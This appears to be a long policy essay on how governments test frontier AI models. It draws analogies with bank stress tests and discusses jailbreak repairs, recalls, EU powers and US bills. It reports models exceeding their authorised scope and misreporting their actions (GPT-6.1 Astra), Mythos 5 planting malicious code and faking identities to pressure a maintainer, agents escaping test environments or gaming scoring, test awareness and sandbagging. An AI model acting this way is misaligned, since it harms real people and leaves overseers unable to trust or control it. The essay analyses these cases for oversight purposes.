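Anthropic made the more famous repair in June 2026, while the government's order kept Fable 5 off the market. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

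Anthropic maintained that the technique Amazon's researchers had reported reached only into this margin. Weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same tasks. If that is right, the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it reported blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now tells the user when it has blocked a request and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

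This is a large measured improvement, but only against one technique. Suppose there are ten ways around a model's safeguards, each of which works half the time, and testers have found one. After the repair, that one works less than 1% of the time. The new classifier may also stop some of the other nine if they resemble the first, but the 99% figure doesn't show how many. An attacker who already knows one of the others may be unaffected by the repair. A bank's extra $0.2 billion in capital, by contrast, can absorb losses from any source.

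A better measure of the repair would come from attackers who don't know the reported technique and start afresh with as much time as before. CAISI may have done something like this. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But that judgement includes the safeguards that failed, so it can't show how much the repair achieved. It may be true of both sets, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

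Anthropic expected people to find more ways around its safeguards, though it knew of none that let them elicit a whole class of harmful behaviour from Fable 5.

The new classifier also flagged more of customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't say how many more. Even a small increase could matter. If people send a million harmless coding requests a day, wrongly blocking one more in every thousand would block an extra 1,000 a day, however few people try the reported technique.

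Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The score would be the closest equivalent in AI testing to the size of a capital shortfall, and it might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how bad the flaw was. But the scale would score one known technique at a time, so a low score would give no information about techniques that haven't been found yet.

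### A developer that failed its own model

OpenAI used a different remedy in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its own testers had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which doesn't name the evaluations.

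The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was probably hard to train away. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* described a choice between a model that persists with difficult tasks and one that stays within its limits. Training a model not to give up may also make it less willing to stop when it should. Banks don't face this problem when they raise capital, because raising money to cover mortgage losses doesn't make their other loans riskier.

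Shelving a model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes some of its own test results seriously. There is less evidence that it would shelve a model because of an outside tester's results. AISI had found a similar fault in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

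The two cases differ somewhat, because OpenAI's own tests had shown GPT-6 Astra behaving better than the model before it. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have met it on AISI's tests.

Shelving a model protects customers, but it doesn't protect everyone else while the developer is still running it. The models that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were being tested at the time. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, Mint reported, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded by pausing training and much other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards, a remedy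 that no government tester could have ordered.

### Models that nobody can recall

None of these remedies works well on an open-weight model after its release. The developer can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded. It can add a filter to its own website, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave the filter out. They can also retrain the model to undo any refusals the developer trained into it. If the developer publishes a repaired version, anyone who wants the faulty one can keep it.

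The last chance to repair a model that anyone can download is before its release, when outside testers need the developer's consent. When CAISI reported on the weak safeguards of GLM-5.2, anyone could already have a copy. The report couldn't lead to the repair of copies already in use, but it could still help a company choose a different model or prompt officials to strengthen defences outside the model, such as the checks that laboratories make before they sell dangerous materials.

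### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has stronger formal powers over AI models than any other body discussed here. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives it these powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

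Before August 2026 the Commission had to ask for access much as AISI does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explained. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request the following:

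- steps to reduce a risk, if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrictions on the model's availability
- the model's withdrawal or recall

If a developer offers its own remedy, the Commission can make it binding. More detailed rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August. They allow the Commission to demand the trained model and, in an emergency, to keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the measures it requested do not work. Bank supervisors in 2009 could check a remedy by counting the new capital, but the Commission would have to test the model again.

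So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. A few days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described investigations as still possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

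The Commission doesn't always know what has happened. Virkkunen said it had learned of some incidents from the press, and a spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one of them (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*), although the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. In September the Commission was still building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its legal power over these incidents is also in doubt. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption covers models still in testing. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model from customers but could do little about the kind of incident that prompted its questions.

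EU law can't solve the problem of open weights either. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence doesn't exempt the developer of a high-risk model from the safety duties. The Commission could fine the developer or make it stop offering the model in Europe, but people there would keep the copies they had.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, which the state's attorney general called "completely foreseeable" (ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026)). Hugging Face had chosen not to sue. A lawsuit may make developers more careful next time, but it can't prevent the damage that led to it.

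### When nobody repairs the fault

In the example of 100 AI models, developers repaired all 40 faulty models before releasing them, at a cost of 1 each. If a developer releases a faulty model without repairing it, the model causes 6 of damage, whatever the tester reported to the developer.

| What happens to the 40 faulty models | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Developers repair all of them completely | 40 |
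| Developers repair 20 and release the other 20 unchanged | 140 |
| Developers repair only part of each model's fault | 200 |
| Developers release all of them unchanged | 240 |

The third row assumes that each faulty model has three flaws that do 2 of damage each, and that the tester finds one. Repairing that flaw causes a delay counted as 1 and leaves 4 of damage, for a total of 5 per model. This is roughly what happens after a repair like Fable 5's, though nobody knows how many flaws remain or how much harm they could do. By contrast, when the supervisor could repair banks for 2 each, the total was 80 and no weakness remained.

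Reassurance could cancel the benefit of a partial repair. If people use these models 25% more because they hear that government testers found a flaw and the developer fixed it, the remaining damage rises from 160 to 200 and the total returns to 240.

In the last row, a tester who found every fault achieved no more than one who found none if only the developers heard the results. Unlike a bank supervisor without money for repairs, an AI tester has little to gain from hiding an unrepaired fault, unless the report would help attackers. If public reports led customers to cut their use of the faulty models by a third, the damage would fall from 240 to 160, though any benefit the customers lost by using them less would offset part of that gain.

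A tester in this position may still be tempted to look mainly for faults that someone can fix. A developer may welcome a report of a hole in its filter, because it can close the hole in a few weeks and then publicize the fix. It will be less pleased to hear that its model ignores instructions when nobody knows a reliable fix. Ministers who pay for the testing would also rather hear about repairs. European supervisors in 2010 had a similar reason not to find shortfalls that their governments couldn't cover.

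Some of this is sensible. If testers could spend a month finding either eight faults that developers will repair or four that they can't, finding the eight would probably prevent more harm this year. But finding the four may matter more in the long run, because nobody will work on repairing a fault that nobody has documented. AISI has not avoided such faults, since it published Astra's simulated attacks and Mythos 5's behaviour without a repair to announce for either. The temptation also affects what testers publish. If they find ten faults and report only the eight that have been repaired, every sentence of their report may be accurate, but the model's users won't know about the two that remain.

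## How long does it take to find out that an AI test was wrong?

European supervisors learned within months that they had been wrong about the Irish banks and Dexia. Errors in bank tests can go unnoticed for longer, as when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed for years. But a weak bank has to pay its creditors every day and publish accounts, so its weakness usually becomes visible. A faulty AI model can work normally for almost everyone who uses it.

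### What a quiet month is worth

Suppose 100 models pass a government test, and 20 of them have a serious fault that the testers missed. If each missed fault has a 60% chance of being found within a month, 12 of the 20 are found. That leaves 88 models with no known fault, and 8 of those are faulty. So if all we know about a model is that it passed the test and no fault was found in the following month, the chance that it has one is 8 in 88, or about 9%, down from 20%.

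Suppose 100 models pass a test, and 20 of them have a fault that the test missed. If each fault has only a 2% chance of appearing within a month, 19.6 of the 20 will still be hidden at the end of the month, on average. The chance that a model with no visible problems has a fault is then 19.6 in 99.6, or 19.7%. That is barely below the original 20%, so people have learned almost nothing from the month.

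| Chance that a missed fault shows itself in a month | Chance of a fault after one quiet month | After twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.1% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 19.7% | 16.4% |

In the bottom row, the chance would fall to 9% after about 45 quiet months. Developers change their models much faster than that. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5.

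The calculation also assumes that anyone who finds a fault reports it. A criminal who finds a way around a model's safeguards has good reason to keep it secret, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety than the table suggests.

How long it takes to find an error depends on what the testers claimed. People can disprove a claim about safeguards in days, while a claim about what a model can do usually takes months to check. Even years without an accident may not be enough to confirm a claim that a model will cause no serious harm.

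### Safeguards can fail within days

The government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release on 9 June 2026, because of the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. At launch, Anthropic had described a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and a universal one unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks in a field such as hacking.

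The claim leaves out jailbreaks that work on a single task, and the bounty hunters had found two of those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, adds that the 1,000 hours were an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, which works out at 36 seconds each. The participants were attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. In both contests, participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back a step after the safeguards had blocked them, as a real attacker might.

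Other testers got very different results from the same or similar safeguards:

- An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model never complied with a harmful single request about hacking.
- Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, needed five days to adapt a technique that got Opus 4.8, with Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.
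- AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

AISI warned that the time and effort it spent did not measure how strong the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to a "compressed testing window". It was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale. But Anthropic published AISI's interim finding on release day, so its readers knew that Fable 5's safeguards could be partly broken in hours and had little reason to be surprised when Amazon's researchers did the same.

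Taken literally, Anthropic's claim still held. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that its testers, including the US government and AISI, had together spent thousands of hours testing, and repeated that none had found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the earlier testers hadn't missed much.

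The safeguards had withstood so much testing that it seemed they would hold for a while, but that impression proved wrong within three days. The government and the company then disagreed about how much the failure mattered, so even when evidence arrives quickly, people may not agree on whether it shows that a test was wrong.

Safeguards get this quick check because many people try to break them and can see at once whether they have succeeded, though some claims of success are wrong. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined another researcher's supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 and found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

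The lack of a universal jailbreak by 30 June is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public could use Fable 5 for only the first three days of the three weeks it had been out.

### Abilities take months to check

Testers know that a model can break into a simulated network as soon as it does, but a failure shows only that it failed under those conditions. For example, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview couldn't solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial system, but a newer version of the model solved it a month later. In June, Mythos 5 failed to solve Cooling Tower, although Anthropic considered it a more capable hacker than Mythos Preview. AISI drew no strong conclusion from that failure and noted that larger computing budgets would probably improve the results.

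Finding out whether a model gives people real help takes longer. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology questions, which raised the fear that they could teach a beginner to make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instruction beyond safety training.

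The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought beforehand that such a doubling was as likely as no effect, and that a useless tool would produce a significant result 5% of the time. Learning only that the result wasn't significant should lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

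Other parts of the trial suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the other group got that far, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%). Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

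The trial therefore showed, at least partly, that the written tests had been too alarming. False alarms take just as long to correct as false reassurance. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors" with chemical and biological weapons. A trial of beginners using 2025 models can't confirm or refute that judgment, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

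### Harm that may never come

Suppose one expert thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 50. These estimates have very different implications for whether the model should be on sale. But a year without such a catastrophe is 99.9% likely if the first expert is right and 98% likely if the second is, so someone who found the two equally credible at the start of that year should still find them almost equally credible at the end.

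Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem. A bank that passes a test for a deep recession may never go through one, but when a recession does come, supervisors can compare each bank's losses with the losses they projected.

When a model contributes to harm, investigators may not learn that it played a part. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, which should reveal some misuse sooner. But if the police uncover a plot a year later, the records will probably have been deleted unless the company had already noticed something. A period without known harm may also be due to other defences. If a supplier refuses to sell dangerous materials to someone whom a model has helped, nobody outside will know that the model's safeguards failed.

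### Models that recognise a test

If waiting doesn't help, testers can look harder at how a model behaves now, but it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, measured this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, including o3, not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

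The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions rarer. The researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement, so the rate in ordinary use might be higher than 0.4%.

Test results can mislead even if a model recognises only some of its tests. If it misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises half its tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, they will measure 1%.

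In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement.

Newer models have not made this easier. Anthropic called Mythos 5's rates of test awareness "significant" and said the model didn't always put that awareness into words, so testers can't rely on reading its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs of awareness inside the model's computations, and found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in conditions of ordinary use.

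Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that treats a task as a game may attack a target it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. This is why AISI was careful about GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, and it makes AISI's serious incident in July 2026 harder to interpret.

Testers also struggle to find out everything a model can do. In the wet-lab trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models. A model could also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In its September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said its monitoring had found no sandbagging. That is somewhat reassuring, but successful sandbagging would look the same as a lack of ability.

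### What went wrong in the tests of 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The traffic came from one of AISI's own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks and had run seven models on them 122 times in total. In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

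In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided.

The incident exposed faults in the test as well as in the models. Some task prompts were misconfigured, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs a model went outside the limits even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also left the internet open and hadn't told the models not to use it against people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit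 that judgement.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI had no system to monitor the test as it ran. AISI found the problem through its general security checks, after traffic through Tor looked odd.

An agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents in the same test found and used them. When AISI reports that a model succeeded in three of ten attempts, readers will assume that the attempts were independent. If later attempts can build on earlier ones, the success rate overstates what a model can do on its own. AISI hasn't suggested that this happened in its published results, but it is auditing past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

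The number of affected runs is also hard to interpret. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of its 43 runs. But most of the actions were part of one line of activity by a single agent, and AISI couldn't tell when the models believed they were dealing with real people.

Other testers besides AISI had this problem. METR, a research group that reviewed the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks earlier, reported in August that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored. A model that attacks the scoring can get a score that is a poor measure of the skill being tested. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April, so outsiders learned of the mistake about three months after it began.

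These incidents gave a quicker answer than waiting for harm to customers would have. In June, Anthropic's researchers had described Mythos 5 as sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's goals but roughly comparable overall to its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Seven weeks later, AISI saw behaviour "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It learned this only because its test was badly contained.

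### Searching for a flaw that someone planted

Researchers can measure how often testers miss flaws without waiting for an accident. One group deliberately gives a model a flaw, and other groups search for it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can score the searchers within days.

Developers often train models with an automated judge that scores their answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in such judges and trained it to exploit them, so that it gave answers the judge would score highly even when these were worse for the user. They asked four teams to investigate the model. Three found the hidden objective by searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts and examining its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model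 questions and read its answers, did not find it.

The failure matters for government testers because developers seldom give them the training data. A version of a model without safeguards helps them measure its abilities but may not help them find a hidden objective. However, the exercise involved only one model, one flaw and four teams, so the results can't show how much of the difference between teams was due to access.

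*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and another team had to identify them. It couldn't do so reliably, because a model that imitates a weaker model well is hard to tell from one that really is weaker. Further training on the task brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Including honest models is useful because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by accusing every model.

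Results like these can replace a guess in the earlier calculation. Suppose half of all new models have a serious fault, and testers find three-quarters of the faults. Of 100 models, 37.5 fail and 62.5 pass, and 12.5 of those that pass are faulty. That is 20%, the figure the earlier calculation started with. If testers find only 30% of the faults, the chance that a passing model is faulty rises to 41%, and if they find 95%, it falls to about 5%. Better testing can therefore lower that chance more than a month without a reported fault would, even if faults surface quickly.

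A score on planted flaws may still overstate how well testers would do on an ordinary model. They know there is something to find, so they may keep looking for longer. The organisers can also plant only flaws they have thought of, and training a flaw into a model may leave traces that an accidental flaw would not. A tester that finds three-quarters of the planted flaws has probably shown the most it can do under good conditions. One that finds few of them has discovered an important weakness in its testing without waiting for a disaster.

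### What a false pass costs the tester

Suppose an extra month of testing would cut the chance of a false pass from 20% to 10%, but would annoy ministers and make the developer less cooperative, which harms the tester by 1 unit. If the public discovers a false pass, the tester's reputation suffers 20 units of harm. If faults have a 60% chance of showing up while people still remember who tested the model, the extra month prevents an average of 1.2 units of reputational harm (0.1 × 0.6 × 20), so it is worth doing even for a tester that cares only about its reputation. If the chance is 2%, the month prevents only 0.04 units, and the same tester will skip it.

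The harm to the public from a missed fault may be the same in both cases. Reputation alone would justify the extra month in the second case only if the tester's loss from discovery were 500 instead of 20.

In Morrison and White's model, bank supervisors worry about their reputation because creditors soon see which banks have failed. AI testers face that kind of check mainly on safeguards, where an outsider can prove them wrong within days. They therefore have good reason to be careful about claiming that a filter works, but much less when claiming that a model won't contribute to a disaster. A warning that a model might contribute to one is almost as hard to disprove, so reputation is also a weak restraint on exaggerating the danger.

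## What would keep an AI testing body from giving false comfort?

If concern for its reputation won't make a testing body careful about claims that nobody can check for years, it needs rules that do. In the second half of 2026, legislators, researchers and companies proposed many such rules for AI testing. Each has drawbacks, and several work badly without the others.

### Findings without a verdict

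A tester can report what it found, how hard it looked and what it left out, without saying whether the model is safe. The effort is worth reporting because a clean result means more after a longer search. Suppose half of all new models have a certain kind of fault, and testers need 100 hours on average to find it when it is there, with the same chance of finding it in each hour. If they find nothing in 20 hours, the chance that the model has the fault is 45%. If they find nothing in 200 hours, it is 12%. Someone who reads only "no fault found" can't tell these cases apart.

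AISI's interim finding on Claude Fable 5 was a report of this kind, because it included how long its testers had worked and how far they had got.

Listing what nobody tested is just as useful. AP contrasts AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Car buyers can easily understand that a crash test doesn't cover the brakes, but people who use one AI model for programming, medical questions and homework are less likely to guess that the government tested only its hacking ability.

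The strongest objection to withholding a verdict is that someone else will give one. Lutnick did this for Fable 5 when he said the government had approved it. Similarly, in 2011 investors could read Dexia's stress test result as a sign of safety despite the EBA's disclaimer. The Bank of England could leave a verdict out of its exploratory scenarios because its annual test provided one, but AI testers have no second test to rely on.

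A tester can reduce false comfort by writing its own one-sentence summary, such as "we got past the safeguards in two days and did not test medical advice", and by correcting ministers and companies in public when they claim more. It could also require any developer that mentions the test to quote the summary, but a developer that can refuse testing may refuse this condition too.

### Deciding what to publish before seeing the results

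A testing body that decides what to publish after seeing the results can withhold embarrassing ones, and officials above it can tell it to do so. A rule set in advance that requires publication makes this much harder. The Federal Reserve promised in advance to publish the results of its second round of pandemic scenarios in 2020. CAISI had no such rule in June 2026, so officials could reportedly pause its reports just by telling it to.

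The publication rule has to treat good and bad results alike. If a tester publishes good results at once and delays bad ones for security reasons, outsiders will soon learn that a missing report means a fault. The tester should therefore delay every report by the same length of time. But models change quickly, and a tester that always waited 90 days would have reported on Fable 5 after its successor was on sale.

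The most detailed American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make some publication mandatory. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed. Every developer of a very large model would also have to publish its risk assessments when it releases the model, but could leave out trade secrets and anything that might harm security or public safety. These exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could use them to withhold most bad news. To prevent this, an outsider with access to the full report would have to check the deletions.

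Since a strict publication rule may also lead developers to refuse voluntary tests, it works best where testing is compulsory.

### Separating the tester from the official who permits release

An official who permits an AI model's release has a reason to keep quiet if she later learns of a serious fault in it, because announcing the fault will expose her own mistake. The bank regulator in Morrison and White's economic model keeps a weak bank open for a similar reason.

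In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, criticises Trump's executive order on AI testing. Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the classified threshold for hacking ability and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use. The Federation admits that this would take extra time and money, but argues that the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

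These centres take no money from AI developers, so they have little reason to please them. But they depend on government contracts, many with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would find it easier to contradict Anthropic than the NSA.

The FRONTIER Act would give the job to private firms called independent verification organisations. The largest developers would each have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A firm that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The secretary would have to give the reasons for a suspension and the conditions for lifting it. That would be an improvement on what happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic over what five U.S. senators called "an undisclosed national security concern".

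The separation is weaker than it first appears. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* complains that the bill creates this under secretary in a single line of its definitions, then relies on that official for most of the rules. The bill also asks the verifiers for a verdict on whether a developer has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer could quote a favourable verdict in its advertising.

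Separation can also leave the tester with no influence. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision. One remedy would be to require the deciding official to publish a reply to each finding, so that an official who ignores the tester at least has to explain why.

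Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would combine the two roles. Under their American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA new models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each one and could extend the review by another 30. Developers could generally release a model only after following the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

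If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, that the NSA finds 70% of the faults in the models it reviews, and that it finishes 70 of every 100 reviews on time. About 6% of the reviewed models and 20% of the others would be faulty at release. Unless the NSA announced which reviews it had finished, customers couldn't tell the two groups apart and would face an average risk of about 10%.

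### Keeping exploration apart from decisions

Developers have a strong incentive to train a model for a test that decides whether they can sell it, and to dispute the test's assumptions. Banks did much the same with the Federal Reserve's stress test.

An AI test with legal force would probably go the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could demand a quick hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Developers should have these rights, but their lawyers will use them to ask how the tests work.

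A testing body could therefore base decisions on a fairly predictable test and have a separate team search for unfamiliar faults with methods that nobody outside knows. The main danger is that review deadlines would take staff away from the search. Suppose a body has 12 testers and each compulsory review occupies three of them for a month. If developers finish two models a month, half the staff can explore, but if they finish four, nobody can. The exploring team also needs a check on how hard it is looking, and researchers could provide one by planting flaws for it to find.

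Exploratory findings are harder to keep free of consequences in AI than in banking. When a bank does badly in an imaginary market crash, supervisors can usually take months to follow up. If the exploring team finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it has to tell the official who decides on the release. Developers will expect this and treat every exploratory session as a possible obstacle to release. As a compromise, an exploratory finding could lead to a formal test for that fault but not block a release by itself.

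The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from House Republicans, would apply a similar idea to accidents by creating a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no power to regulate, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. Companies would have less reason to hide facts from the board, but it would start work only after an incident.

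### Access and money guaranteed by law

A law can stop a developer from refusing a test and make it harder for a government to close the testing body. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law. Transformer reports that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, a third of it from a loan, and that the bill would allow $20 million a year, the most House rules permitted. An earlier draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have allowed $100 million.

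The bill would mostly let CAISI continue its current work with more security, which might help it recruit. It wouldn't protect CAISI's reports unless it also required CAISI to publish them, and a president could still leave the centre without a permanent head. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department because the department's main task is to promote economic growth.

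Britain has debated compulsory testing without committing to it. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach, but that AISI was already getting the main models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). His point about existing access looked much weaker after AISI lost access in September. A British law might not have prevented that, because the White House had reportedly asked for the delay. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might release its model in Britain later.

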